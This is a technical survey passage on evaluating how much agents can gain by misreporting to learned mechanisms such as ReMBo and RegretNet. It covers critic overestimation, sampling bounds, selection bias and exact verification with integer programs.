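Player 2 has a training loss of 1.25 on this example but a gain of 0.75. When both players are A, reporting T makes player 1 give way. Player 2 then gains 2 by daring or 1 by playing Chicken, and the loss includes both gains, so this profile contributes 3. When both are T, player 1 dares whatever player 2 reports. Daring back gains 1 after either report, so the loss includes the same gain twice. The average is (3 + 0 + 0 + 2)/4 = 1.25. The same calculation gives player 1 a loss of 0.75 and a gain of 0.5.

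With exact predictions, the loss is zero only when the gain is zero. Otherwise it lies between the gain and the gain multiplied by the number of report-action pairs, which is four here. A sum penalizes every profitable deviation at once, whereas a maximum would penalize only the best one. But the sum can rank two mechanisms wrongly. A mechanism with one deviation that gains 1 has a loss of 1, while a mechanism with three deviations that gain 0.5 each has a loss of 1.5, even though an agent can gain only half as much from it. An evaluator should therefore not report the training loss as the violation, or use it to compare games with different numbers of types and actions.

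Changing one recommendation in the Chicken example shows how welfare trades off against incentives. If the mechanism recommends that both players dare when both are T, player 2's gain falls to 0.5 because player 2 no longer has a reason to disobey. Player 1's gain falls to zero because an A player who claims to be T now faces a T player who dares. The average total payoff falls only from 3.75 to 3.5.

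No deterministic recommender can eliminate the gain. For nobody to gain by disobeying, T players must always dare, A players must give way to them, and when two A players meet, one must dare and the other give way. The A player who has to give way can then gain 2 by claiming to be T, because this makes the other player give way.

ReMBo discourages agents from staying out by training the remaining agents to punish them. In the example, it could recommend that player 1 dare whenever player 2 submits no report, which limits player 2's payoff to 1. But if player 1 is A and player 2 dares, carrying out the punishment earns player 1 nothing, while giving way would earn a payoff of 1. Guresti and colleagues acknowledge that agents may not want to punish. They consider the approach reasonable because the recommended policies would be computer code, which is hard to change during play.

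### Results against the baselines

Guresti and colleagues built ReMBo on three existing multi-agent learning methods, MA-TD3, VDN and DQN with a shared reward. They compared each version with the original method, which maximises total payoff and ignores incentives. They ran every experiment with five random seeds.

Violations were computed exactly in two repeated games, Chicken and Stag Hunt. In Stag Hunt, players choose between a joint hunt and a safe catch of their own. A deterministic recommender assigns one of four action pairs to each of four type profiles, so there are only 4⁴ = 256 recommenders, few enough to enumerate by brute force. The original methods achieved the highest welfare but had larger violations than ReMBo, several times larger in Chicken.

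The lane-changing game has 15 or 30 drivers, each with one of two private destinations. They enter in groups, choose between two lanes and can switch at two later points. One lane has three times the delay of the other, but it can be faster when the other is crowded. In two congestion games, 10 drivers choose routes on a small network where some roads have a fixed delay and others get slower as more drivers use them. ReMBo had lower estimated violations than the original methods in all these games, although the original VDN eventually came close in the lane-changing game. ReMBo also often achieved higher welfare, which Guresti and colleagues attribute to better exploration.

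They report the violations as plots without numerical values, so the results are better for ranking the methods than for judging how truthful ReMBo is. They also plot critic-based estimates for Chicken and Stag Hunt, where the exact violations are known, but do not quantify how far the estimates are from the exact values. Even close agreement would be weak evidence that the estimates are accurate in a game with 30 drivers, just as the accuracy of ALGnet's search with two items did not indicate its accuracy with ten.

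### How a critic can misstate the gain

In the larger games, Guresti and colleagues save the recommended policies at intervals during training and apply the final critics to them at the end, instead of training a deviator to play against the finished policies. The result is a prediction, so unlike the payoff from actually playing a deviation, it does not prove that an agent can gain anything.

One error comes from taking a maximum over noisy predictions. Suppose m deviations all earn exactly as much as honesty, and the critic's errors are independent and uniform between −e and e. The deviation with the highest prediction usually has a large positive error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) shows that the maximum is too high by e(m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. In Chicken, two reports and two actions give four combinations. With errors of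 up to 0.5, the critic would predict an average gain of 0.3 where none exists. With 20 possible destinations and five routes, there are 100 combinations and the average would be 0.49. The error is smaller if most deviations are much worse than honesty, because noise is then less likely to give one of them the highest prediction.

This is a form of selection bias, and it can build up over a game. A critic usually learns from the immediate payoff plus its own prediction for the next step. If that prediction is the maximum over several actions, some of the overestimate passes back to the current step and then to the step before it. In ReMBo, only the prediction for the deviator includes such a maximum. The prediction for honest play uses the recommended action, so subtracting it does not cancel the error.

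Experiments with Atari games show that the problem is common. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared a critic's predictions with the payoffs its policy earned, and found that the standard method, DQN, consistently overestimated payoffs, sometimes vastly. Their correction, Double DQN, uses one network to choose an action and an older copy of it to predict the payoff. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) reports a larger test, in which Double DQN still overestimated payoffs in 56 of 57 games. Versions whose two predictors shared fewer parameters often underestimated payoffs instead. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a corrected critic is unbiased, or that any remaining error is upward.

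This error does not necessarily grow with the number of agents. *QSIM* (2026) derives an upper bound on it that grows with the square root of the number of agents, but that bound is for a maximum over all agents' joint actions, while a deviator chooses only its own report and actions.

Missing data can bias the estimate in either direction. In ReMBo's published algorithm, the critics learn from agents who follow the recommendations but sometimes act at random. In the lane-changing game, the share of random actions falls to 15 percent. If a random action is equally likely to be either of two options, a driver makes a particular unrecommended choice 7.5 percent of the time and makes three such choices in a row on about one trip in 2,400. Earlier trips include more random choices, but the other drivers also acted at random more often then, so those trips provide less evidence about what happens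 when one driver deviates and everyone else obeys.

A critic with little data about a deviation may greatly overestimate its payoff. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) examined critics trained on fixed datasets with continuous actions. The action with the highest predicted payoff was almost always at the limit of the allowed range, well outside the data, where the critic had no examples to correct its predictions.

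Missing data can also hide a real gain. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) trained best responses for both players from one shared set of recorded games, and used them to build up strategies meant to be hard to exploit. In Kuhn poker, a tiny game in which the recordings covered every situation, this worked almost as well as training each best response separately. In Leduc poker, the recordings left gaps, the learned best responses missed profitable deviations, and progress stalled while the strategies were still more exploitable than those from separate training.

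Recording deviations on purpose helped. When players took half their actions from the best response currently in training, the resulting strategies were nearly as hard to exploit as those from separate training and took half as many training games to produce. Random exploration helped less, and at rates above 40 percent it was worse than no exploration. In this method all the players explore, so each best response trains against slightly altered opponents. An evaluator can avoid that by letting only the deviator explore.

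Theory supports the need for such data. A dataset that covers the best policy is enough to find a good policy for a single agent. For games, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) requires data on everything that one player could reach by deviating from the equilibrium. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) notes that covering only the equilibrium gives no guarantee. For example, if every recorded driver obeyed the navigation service, the records cannot show whether an unused side street would have been faster.

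ReMBo's published formulas contain another source of error. When the deviator lies, the other agents should follow, for the whole game, the policies that the lie produced. In the formulas, they follow these policies only in the first step, then switch to the ones they would have received after an honest report. Suppose two A players play ten rounds of the Chicken example. By reporting T, player 2 gains 2 in every round, or 20 in total. A critic that learned these formulas perfectly would predict a gain of 2 in the first round and nothing afterwards. The formulas can also overestimate the gain, if a lie clears the road at the start of a trip but causes a jam later. If the code follows the formulas, more training would not fix this.

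Using the final critics to evaluate older policies causes a similar mismatch. The critics' predictions for later steps are based on the policies from the end of training, so the last point on each curve of estimated violations is more reliable than the earlier points.

The comparison with the original methods may also favour ReMBo, because only ReMBo trains to lower the gain that the critic predicts. Like an auction trained against a weak search, it may have found policies whose gain the critic underestimates. Exact calculations show that ReMBo reduces violations in Chicken and Stag Hunt, but in the larger games some of its measured advantage could come from critic error.

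### Playing out the predicted deviation

An evaluator with a simulator can check the critic with little compute. For each held-out type profile, the evaluator takes the report and actions with the highest predicted payoff, plays them against the frozen policies, and subtracts the payoff of honest play. The report has to stay the same throughout the episode, so this test also exposes the error in ReMBo's formulas.

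Let C be the average gain that the critic predicts, G the average gain from playing the deviation, and V the true violation. The critic's total error is then

C − V = (C − G) − (V − G).

The evaluator can measure C − G, the critic's error about its own chosen deviation, but cannot use this test to measure V − G, the search gap.

Suppose a critic for player 2 in the Chicken example finds the profitable lie but not the profitable disobedience, and predicts a gain of 0.75. This equals the true violation, so the critic appears to have no error. But playing the deviation it found gains only 0.5. The critic overstated the gain from the lie by 0.25, which cancels the 0.25 it missed from disobedience. If C is close to G, the critic is accurate about the deviation it found, but there may still be a better one. The evaluator has to train a new deviator to look for it, and can start from the critic's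 deviation.

When there is no simulator, recorded play can correct some of the error. Abe and Kaneko (2020), in *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, estimate exploitability by adding a correction to the critic's prediction. The correction compares predicted with observed payoffs and gives more weight to actions that the deviator would take often but that are rare in the data. Suppose a critic predicts a payoff of 5 for taking a side street. Ten of 100 recorded drivers took it, apparently at random, and earned 3 on average. Each of those trips gets a weight of 10, so the average correction is 0.1 × 10 × (3 − 5) = −2, and the corrected estimate is 3. If none of the drivers had taken the side street, there would be no data to correct the prediction, and the estimate would stay at 5.

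### Sharing a deviator across changing policies

Another way to avoid training a new deviator after every update is to train one deviator alongside the policies. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) does this with a network that takes all the players' current strategies as input and returns a best response for each player. Training adjusts the strategies to reduce the gains from these responses and the network to increase them.

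In Martin and Sandholm's simplest example, one player chooses a number x and wants the product xy to be large, while the other chooses y and wants it to be small. The second player should choose a negative y when x is positive and a positive y when x is negative. An ordinary learner has to relearn y every time x changes sign, and the two players keep cycling. A network that takes x as input can learn both answers and switch between them immediately. In tests that ranged from this game to Kuhn poker with two and three players, ApproxED converged faster than earlier methods, some of which did not converge at all. They do not prove that the method converges in general.

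Like ALGnet's misreporter, a shared network will often do worse in any one case than a search for that case alone. Its input can also become very large. When the strategies are neural networks, ApproxED's network takes all their parameters as input. A network like ReMBo's in the matrix games, with two hidden layers of 64 units, has 4,096 weights between those layers alone.

Martin and Sandholm's alternative keeps ten candidate responses for each player and uses whichever currently earns the most. In some games, one candidate always earned the most, so the others were never trained. Martin and Sandholm fixed this by training every candidate, with more weight on the better ones. If payoffs are noisy, choosing the best candidate introduces selection bias.

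ApproxED scores each response by the payoff it earns in the game, without a critic, so its errors are easier to interpret than ReMBo's. A weak response can make the estimated gain too low but, apart from sampling error and selection bias, cannot make it too high.

For the final test, an evaluator can replace the shared deviator with new ones. Bighashdel and colleagues did something similar in three simulated games with continuous movement, where exact best responses are infeasible to compute. They built the strategies from shared recordings, then trained three new deviators per player from different random starts. They trained each deviator on twice as many games as they had used for a round of best responses during training, and kept the best of the three.

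## Sampling type profiles and the statistical error

After a search selects a deviation, the evaluator estimates its average gain by playing it on type profiles drawn from the prior. The estimate can be too high or too low by chance, and sampling more profiles shrinks this error. More profiles do not help if the evaluator scores the deviation on the same data used to select it, or draws the profiles from the wrong distribution. Either mistake can cause an error much larger than ordinary sampling error.

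### Scoring one deviation

Suppose a lie saves a driver two minutes on average, but trip times vary by about ten minutes with the weather and the traffic. An evaluator who simulates the lie on some days and honesty on others needs many days to detect the two-minute saving. Simulating both with the same weather and other drivers removes most of the variation from the comparison. The evaluator therefore takes the difference between the two payoffs on each profile and seed, then averages these differences, as in the scoring run for a trained deviator.

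If A and B are the two payoffs, the variance of their difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B), so pairing helps whenever A and B tend to be high on the same days. With a standard deviation of 10 minutes for each trip and a correlation of 0.95 on shared days, the difference has a standard deviation of 3.2 minutes on shared days and 14.1 minutes on separate days. Reaching a standard error of 0.1 minutes requires 1,000 pairs of trips on shared days or 20,000 pairs on separate days.

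Sharing a seed between two runs works only if each random event uses the same random numbers in both. If a driver takes an extra turn in one run, the simulator may draw one more random number, and every later event will then use different numbers in the two runs. Giving the weather, the accidents and each driver's choices their own seeds prevents this.

Pairing is often impossible in live systems. An advertiser can enter only one bid in each auction, so the method in *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* uses different auctions for honest and deviating bids, and the estimated gain includes the noise from both averages.

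Repeated runs on one profile do not count as new profiles. If an evaluator runs 100 seeds on each of 1,000 profiles and the gain depends mostly on the types, the 100,000 results are barely more informative than one result per profile. The safe method is to average the results for each profile across seeds and treat the 1,000 averages as the data.

### How many profiles are enough

Hoeffding's inequality gives an answer that holds for any distribution of gains. If N independent gains lie in a range of width c, the probability that their average is wrong by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2Nε²/c²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for N gives

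N = c² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For gains between −1 and 1, c is 2. Estimating the gain to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence therefore takes 4 × 3.69 / 0.0002, or about 73,800 profiles. Halving the error takes four times as many. An evaluator who only needs a lower bound on the gain can replace ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ), which reduces the 73,800 profiles to about 59,900.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which half the gains are −1 and half are 1. Paired gains usually vary much less. Mishra, Cousins and Greenwald (2022), in *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games*, use Bennett's inequality, which limits the error to

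c ln(2/δ) / (3N) + √(2v ln(2/δ) / N),

where v is the variance of the gains. If their standard deviation is 0.1, the same accuracy takes about 1,180 profiles. The true variance is normally unknown, and a version of the inequality that estimates it from the sample needs about 2,650. The familiar interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average would need only about 380, but it relies on the average being roughly normally distributed.

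That approximation fails when the whole gain comes from a few rare profiles. Suppose a lie gains 1 on one profile in 1,000 and nothing on the others. A sample of 1,000 profiles has a 37 percent chance of containing no profitable case. Every measured gain is then zero, so the standard error is also zero and the interval contains only zero, although the true average gain is 0.001. The bootstrap, which redraws from the sample to estimate how much the average varies, gives the same result because every value in the sample is zero. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019) warn in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* that bootstrap intervals can be too optimistic when the data are skewed or contain outliers. The estimated-variance version of Bennett's inequality still allows an error of 0.016 here because it also depends on the largest possible gain.

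### Selection bias

These intervals apply to a deviation that the evaluator chose before seeing the data. Suppose instead that a search tries 100 deviations whose true gains are all zero, and estimates each gain with an independent, normally distributed error and a standard error of 0.01. The highest estimate will be about 0.025 on average. In 92 percent of such searches, at least one estimate will be more than 1.96 standard errors above zero, so that deviation will look significantly profitable.

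The bias grows slowly with the number of deviations. The expected best score is about 0.015 for ten deviations and 0.032 for 1,000. The bias is smaller when the deviations are similar and the evaluator scores them on the same profiles, because their errors are then positively correlated.

Scoring the chosen deviation on held-out profiles removes the bias. Searching with too few profiles then does less damage, because it can only lead to a poor choice of deviation, which makes the estimate too low. But an evaluator who adjusts the search based on the held-out score is using those profiles to search, and needs fresh ones for the final score.

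Without a held-out set, the estimated gain from deviating can be too high. To test its learned bidding strategies, *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions* tries 1,024 bids against 4,096 sampled sets of opposing values and scores the best bid on the same sample. In a first-price auction with two bidders and values between 0 and 10, this gives an average gain of 0.0011. Against an opponent who plays the auction's known exact equilibrium, the learned strategy loses less than 0.0001. The opponents differ slightly between the two tests, but selection bias probably explains part of the gap.

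Taking the maximum separately on each profile has the same fault if the payoffs are noisy. Suppose an evaluator tries 100 deviations with no true gain on each of 10,000 profiles, runs each one once, and keeps the best result for each profile. If the noise in a single run has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of these maxima is about 0.25. Its standard error is only 0.0004, so the evaluator would confidently report a large gain, and adding profiles would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the bias. In effect, the calculation gives the gain of a deviator who can foresee every random event. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the deviation for each profile with one set of seeds and scoring it on the same profile with another.

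Instead of using held-out profiles, one can widen the interval until it covers all the candidates at once. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues do this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted failure probability δ by the number of estimates. With K deviations, Hoeffding's formula becomes N = c² ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²). For 100 deviations, N rises from 73,800 profiles to about 165,900. Because N grows with the logarithm of K, even the 10³⁰ possible misreports in a ten-item auction would require only about 1.5 million profiles, although evaluating every misreport would be infeasible.

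The correction is too conservative when many deviations are nearly identical. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues also use Rademacher averages, which attach a random plus or minus sign to each sample and measure how closely the best-fitting payoffs match the signs. The payoffs from many similar deviations can't match random signs much better than the payoffs from one, so the extra deviations add little to the error bound.

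### Covering every lie at once

Counting deviations fails when a report can be any number in a range. Balcan and colleagues solve this for the worst-type interim gain, which is a maximum over all pairs of true and reported types. If n agents have independent types and payoffs between −1 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true maximum ≤ maximum in the sample + 2√((2d/N) ln(eN/d)) + 2√(ln(2n/δ) / (2N)).

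N is the number of sampled profiles of the other agents, e is about 2.718, and d is the *pseudo-dimension*, which replaces the number of deviations. The pseudo-dimension measures how freely an agent can shape its payoffs across different opponents by changing its type and report.

A first-price auction shows how to find d. Take one rival who bids 0.2 and another who bids 0.4, and set a threshold of 0.2 for the payoff against the first and 0.1 for the payoff against the second. Four choices of value and bid produce every combination of results:

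| Value | Bid | Payoff against 0.2 | Payoff against 0.4 | Above first threshold | Above second threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | No | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | No | No |

With three rivals there are eight combinations, and Balcan and colleagues prove that no choice of rivals and thresholds makes all eight possible. A bidder earns the same amount against every rival they beat and nothing against the rest, which doesn't allow enough variation to produce all eight. The pseudo-dimension is the largest number of rivals for which every combination is possible, so here d is 2.

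With N = 100,000, n = 2 and δ = 0.05, the first error term is 0.043 and the second is 0.009, for a total of about 0.053. *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* (Pieroth and Sandholm, 2024) states the bound for the same payoff range with constants twice as large, which gives 0.106. The larger figure is safer because errors of this kind scale with the width of the payoff range, which is 2. With the larger constants, an error of 0.01 takes about 15 million profiles, roughly 200 times as many as scoring a single fixed deviation requires.

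Selection bias does no harm in this formula because it overestimates the sample maximum, and an upper limit remains valid if it is too high. However, the formula requires the true maximum over the sample, and a search over infinitely many types and reports may not find it.

Balcan and colleagues offer two ways to replace the infinite set with a finite one. The first builds a cover step by step. Each pair of types produces a list of gains, one for each sampled profile, and the procedure keeps adding a pair whose list differs by more than a chosen tolerance from the list of every pair already in the cover. When no such pair remains, the best pair in the cover is within the tolerance of the best overall. This works for any type space, but finding the next pair can be hard, and the guaranteed limit on the number of steps is about 10³² for d = 2, 100,000 profiles and a tolerance of 0.01.

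The second way is to search an evenly spaced grid, which works if the jumps in payoff do not cluster. Balcan and colleagues call this property *dispersion*. The sampled payoffs are (w, k)-dispersed if at most k of the N payoff functions have a jump within distance w of any one report. Searching a grid with a point within w of every report then adds at most 4Lw + 8k/N to the error, where L bounds how steeply payoffs change between jumps.

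In the first-price example, where a bidder tries only multiples of 0.25, w is 0.125. A window of that size contains at most two jumps when the four rival bids are spread out, but one window contains all four when the bids are clustered.

A realistic grid gives a much tighter error bound. With 100,000 rivals spread evenly between 0 and 1 and w = 0.001, a window contains about 200 jumps on average. If no window contains more than 300, the grid adds at most 0.028 to the error. The auction's true worst-type gain is 0.25, so with the safer constants the guaranteed upper limit would be about 0.38. But if half the rivals bid exactly 0.5, k is at least 50,000 and the error bound rises to 4, which is larger than any possible gain.

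The rivals' behaviour therefore matters as well as their types. Pieroth and Sandholm extend the method to bidders who do not report honestly, and show that their bids must change neither too quickly nor too slowly with their values. If everyone bids half their value, the bids are packed twice as tightly, so each window contains twice as many jumps. A reserve price or a budget limit can lead many types to submit the same bid, which breaks the condition.

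The guarantees also weaken quickly as auctions grow. Apart from constants and logarithms, the error for a first-price auction of ℓ items to n bidders, with bids on bundles, contains the factor (n + 1)²ˡ. With two bidders and ten items, the factor is about 3.5 billion. Balcan and colleagues derived d from the simple written rules of standard auctions, but for a learned auction somebody would have to work it out for the particular network.

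### Putting samples where they are needed

Regret-UCB, the algorithm from *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions*, concentrates its auctions on promising bids. In each round, the advertiser takes part in n auctions and divides them at random into m + 1 groups. One group receives the honest bid, and each of the others receives a different deviating bid. The algorithm chooses the m bids with the highest values of

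average payoff so far + 2U √(2(m + 1) ln t / (n T)),

where t is the round, T is the number of times the algorithm has used that bid, and payoffs lie between −U and U. A bid can therefore earn another trial in two ways, by having paid well or by having had few trials.

The tests of the algorithm used simulated auctions for five advertising slots, with 20 rival bidders and 1,000 possible bids. Splitting each round's 1,024 auctions into eight groups worked best for an advertiser with a known value. With 64 groups, the algorithm tested more bids, but each average came from 16 auctions instead of 128, and the results became erratic. Four groups worked best when the algorithm also had to find the value at which the advertiser had the most to gain. In both tasks, the algorithm had a smaller error than choosing bids at random or usually choosing the bids with the best averages so far.

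For the second task, one version of the algorithm reuses each auction's result for bidders with different true values. The outcome depends on the bid and not on the bidder's true value, so results for a bid of 6 show what an honest bidder with value 6 would earn and what a bidder with any other value would earn by bidding 6. With m + 1 bids, the algorithm can compare m(m + 1) combinations of true value and false bid.

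The paper's error guarantee covers only underestimates. In each round the algorithm keeps the highest of several noisy averages, and the proof relies on this maximum being, on average, at least as high as the true payoff of the best bid tested. This selection bias favors overestimates, and a footnote reports that the version with interchangeable values and bids sometimes overestimated the gain.

Mishra and colleagues reduce the sampling needed in games where a simulator returns noisy payoffs for each combination of strategies. Earlier algorithms stopped sampling a combination once its payoff was accurate enough. *Regret pruning* also stops sampling a combination when the confidence intervals show that a player could clearly do better with another strategy. In random two-player games with 40 actions each, the new rules saved over 50 percent of the simulations at the smallest target errors,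 or over 40 percent when the guarantee also had to cover players who randomise.

Dropping an action from sampling early can badly distort the estimated gain, as Mishra and colleagues show with a counterexample to an earlier pruning rule. One action has a true payoff of 2 and the other has a true payoff of 1. After an imprecise first batch of samples, the algorithm estimates the worse action's payoff at 1.45 and stops sampling it. Further samples give an estimate of 1.8 for the better action. The estimated gain from switching to the better action is then 0.35, but the true gain is 1. The earlier rule was supposed to guarantee that a gain estimated at 0.4 or less was truly no more than 0.8. In a test of a mechanism, the worse action could be honest play, so an evaluator should keep sampling the payoff from honest play even when it is clearly lower.

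An evaluator who computes a new 95 percent interval after every batch and stops as soon as one excludes zero is more likely to report a gain that doesn't exist than one who checks only once. Mishra and colleagues fix the number of batches in advance and divide the failure probability among them. With ten batches and a single deviation, this raises Hoeffding's requirement from 73,800 profiles to about 119,800, but the evaluator can stop much sooner if the gain is large.

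Bounding the error in each payoff separately is less efficient than pairing the payoffs. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues show that if every payoff is accurate to within ε, every gain is accurate to within 2ε, because the errors in the two payoffs being compared may point in opposite directions. Pairing estimates both payoffs on the same profiles and seeds, so much of that error cancels.

### Rare types

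A sample drawn from the prior contains few rare types, and the worst-type gain may depend entirely on them. *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions* reports both average and worst-type gains for a first-price auction with ten bidders whose values have a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 10. The average gain from deviating is 0.012, and the largest gain for any sampled type is 2.17, about 180 times as much. At most about 0.5 percent of types can gain 2.17, since otherwise the average would be higher. The training method maximises average payoff, which changes little when the bids of such rare types improve.

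The figure of 2.17 is the largest of thousands of noisy estimates, so selection bias pushes it up. It could also be too low, because a type that the sample missed might gain more.

*Stratified sampling* lets the evaluator control how many rare types are sampled. The evaluator divides the types into groups, draws a chosen number from each, and weights each group's average by the group's probability under the prior. Suppose 1 percent of types gain 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the rest gain nothing on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Among 10,000 types drawn at random, about 100 are rare, and their average gain has a standard error of 0.05. Drawing 5,000 from each group reduces that to 0.007. It also cuts the standard error of the overall average from 0.0007 to 0.0003, because most of the uncertainty came from the rare group. Without the weights, the overall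 average would be 0.25 instead of the true 0.005.

Stratifying helps only if the evaluator knows which types to look for. The evaluator can find candidates by recording which types gained the most during the search. The evaluator can then fix the most promising type and its best lie, draw new types for the other agents, and estimate the gain in that case without selection bias.

### Correlated types

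When types are correlated, an agent can infer something about the others' types from its own. A driver heading for the stadium on match day can expect many others to be going there too. To measure an interim gain, the evaluator has to draw the other agents' types from their distribution conditional on the deviator's type.

Drawing agents' types independently when they are actually correlated can change the size and even the sign of the measured gain from lying. Suppose two drivers are each equally likely to be going to the airport or the stadium, and a lie saves the driver who tells it 4 minutes if both have the same destination but adds 2 minutes if they differ. With independent types, the lie saves 1 minute on average. If the destinations match 90 percent of the time, it saves 3.4 minutes, and if they match only 10 percent of the time, it adds 1.4 minutes.

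Conditional sampling is easy if the prior is a simulator that can start from a given type. If the evaluator has only a list of recorded profiles and types are continuous, no type will appear twice, so the list has only one draw of the others' types for each type. *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions* gives no estimate of the gain from deviating in its correlated auctions, because the conditional distributions may be unavailable and sampling from them takes extra computation.

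To solve this, Pieroth and Sandholm group each agent's similar types into cells and treat all samples in a cell as if they came from the same conditional distribution. This adds an error that depends on the *total variation distance* between the conditional distributions in the cell, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. Smaller cells reduce that distance but contain fewer samples. Dividing 100,000 profiles evenly among 100 cells leaves 1,000 in each, so the sampling error within a cell is ten times as large as for the whole sample. The guarantee covers the average interim gain, so a large error in one cell has little effect if its types are rare.

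Balcan and colleagues also published a guarantee for correlated types, but withdrew it after Pieroth and Sandholm pointed out that the argument did not cover bidders whose lies depend on their type. For example, a driver may gain nothing on average by always claiming to be going to the stadium, but gain a great deal by claiming this only when going to the airport.

### A wrong prior

Every estimate so far assumes that the sampled profiles resemble those the mechanism will receive in use. Otherwise, the average converges to the gain under the wrong distribution. For one fixed deviation with gains between −1 and 1, the error can be as large as twice the total variation distance between the assumed and the true prior. A distance of 0.05 therefore allows an error of 0.1, which is ten times the sampling error from 73,800 profiles. Drawing more samples from the assumed prior would not reveal this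 error.

The error can go either way, but estimating the prior from past bids, a common source of data, makes a manipulable mechanism look less manipulable than it is. Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. In equilibrium each bids half their value, so the recorded bids lie between 0 and 0.5. An evaluator who takes these bids for true values will find an average interim gain from lying of 0.042, half the true figure of 0.083.

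Testing a live auction avoids assuming a prior, but the distribution may change during the test. Regret-UCB assumes that it stays the same and leaves changing conditions to future work. With a simulator, the evaluator can repeat the search and the scoring under several plausible priors. If the gain is 0.01 under one and 0.08 under another, the difference is a better indication of the uncertainty than either confidence interval.

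### Two kinds of random seed

Training is another source of randomness. A deviator's result depends on the random seed of its training run, and the system under test would also have been different with another seed. Evaluators should treat these two kinds of variation differently.

For one finished system, only the deviator with the largest gain matters. If three deviators gain 0, 0 and 0.10, the violation is at least 0.10. Their average, 0.033, describes how well the search usually works and understates what an agent could gain.

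A claim about a training method requires several trained mechanisms, because any one may have come out unusually well or badly. Suppose a designer trains five mechanisms with different seeds, and the best deviators gain 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.10 and 0.03. The average is 0.04, but a standard 95 percent interval for the method's average extends 0.042 on either side. Scoring each deviator on a million more profiles would hardly narrow the interval, because almost all the uncertainty comes from having only five mechanisms.

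*Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions* repeats most of its training runs ten times. In its largest first-price auction, with six bidders and six items, the estimated average gain for one group of bidders was 0.0015, with a standard deviation of 0.0003 across runs. For a more complicated pricing rule, each training step took over four minutes instead of about a second, so the paper includes only two runs.

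## Bounding the gain from above

Searching for profitable deviations gives a lower bound on how much an agent can gain. An upper bound must cover every possible deviation, including those the search did not try. If the network is small enough, a solver can find the best deviation exactly. Otherwise, an evaluator can test a grid of deviations and prove a limit on how much the payoff can rise between grid points.

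Suppose a report is a number between 0 and 1, and the payoff changes by at most 3 per unit change in the report. If the evaluator tries a grid of reports 0.01 apart, every other report is within 0.005 of a grid point and can earn at most 0.015 more than that point. If the best lie on the grid gains 0.02, no lie gains more than 0.035. Without the limit of 3, the grid search would show only that the maximum gain is at least 0.02.

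In *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification*, Bosshard, Bünz and colleagues (2018) give an extreme example of what they call the false precision problem. If an evaluator considers only bids of zero, it finds no profitable deviation for any bidder, so the violation appears to be exactly zero.

### Solving for the best lie

In *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020), Curry, Goldstein and colleagues modify RegretNet so that a solver can find a bidder's best misreport exactly. They write the network as an integer program, which maximises a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers.

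Most units in the network output x = max(0, y), where y is a weighted sum of their inputs. If y must lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, the program can represent the unit with an extra variable δ, which is either 0 or 1, and four constraints:

x ≥ 0,  x ≥ y,  x ≤ uδ,  x ≤ y − l(1 − δ).

When δ is 1, the second and fourth constraints force x to equal y. When δ is 0, the first and third force x to be 0. A unit whose input always has the same sign needs no δ, so Curry and colleagues add a training term that encourages such units and makes the program faster to solve.

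Other parts of RegretNet are not made of straight pieces. Its last allocation step, softmax, uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities of winning. Curry and colleagues replace it with sparsemax, which picks the valid probabilities closest to the scores. Sparsemax turns scores of 0.9 and 0.3 into probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and scores of 1.5 and 0.2 into 1 and 0. They also replace a smooth curve in the payment rule with straight segments.

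The payment rule is also difficult to handle, because RegretNet charges a fraction of the reported value of what the bidder receives, so the program has to multiply variables. Curry and colleagues either use a slower solver that can handle this, or let the network set the payment directly and penalise overcharging during training. The second method overcharged honest bidders on about 5 percent of profiles, by at most 0.0083.

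The solver then maximises one bidder's payoff over all allowed reports, with the other bidders' reports fixed. This gives the exact ex-post regret on that profile and the lie that achieves it. The table compares average regrets from gradient search and from the solver. For two bidders, it gives the first bidder's results.

| Bidders and items | Payment | Training for speed | Gradient search | Solver | Share found | Time per profile |
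|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Fraction of value | No | 0.014 | 0.019 | 73% | 25.6 s |
| 1 and 2 | Fraction of value | Yes | 0.003 | 0.004 | 70% | 7.2 s |
| 1 and 2 | Set directly | Yes | 0.009 | 0.011 | 84% | 0.03 s |
| 2 and 2 | Fraction of value | No | 0.009 | 0.014 | 64% | 13.9 s |
| 2 and 2 | Fraction of value | Yes | 0.008 | 0.013 | 63% | 5.8 s |
| 2 and 2 | Set directly | Yes | 0.006 | 0.011 | 53% | 5.5 s |

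Gradient search therefore found between 53 and 84 percent of the true average regret. Curry and colleagues ran the search on 3,000 profiles and the solver on 1,000 different ones, but sampling error should change these shares by only a few percentage points.

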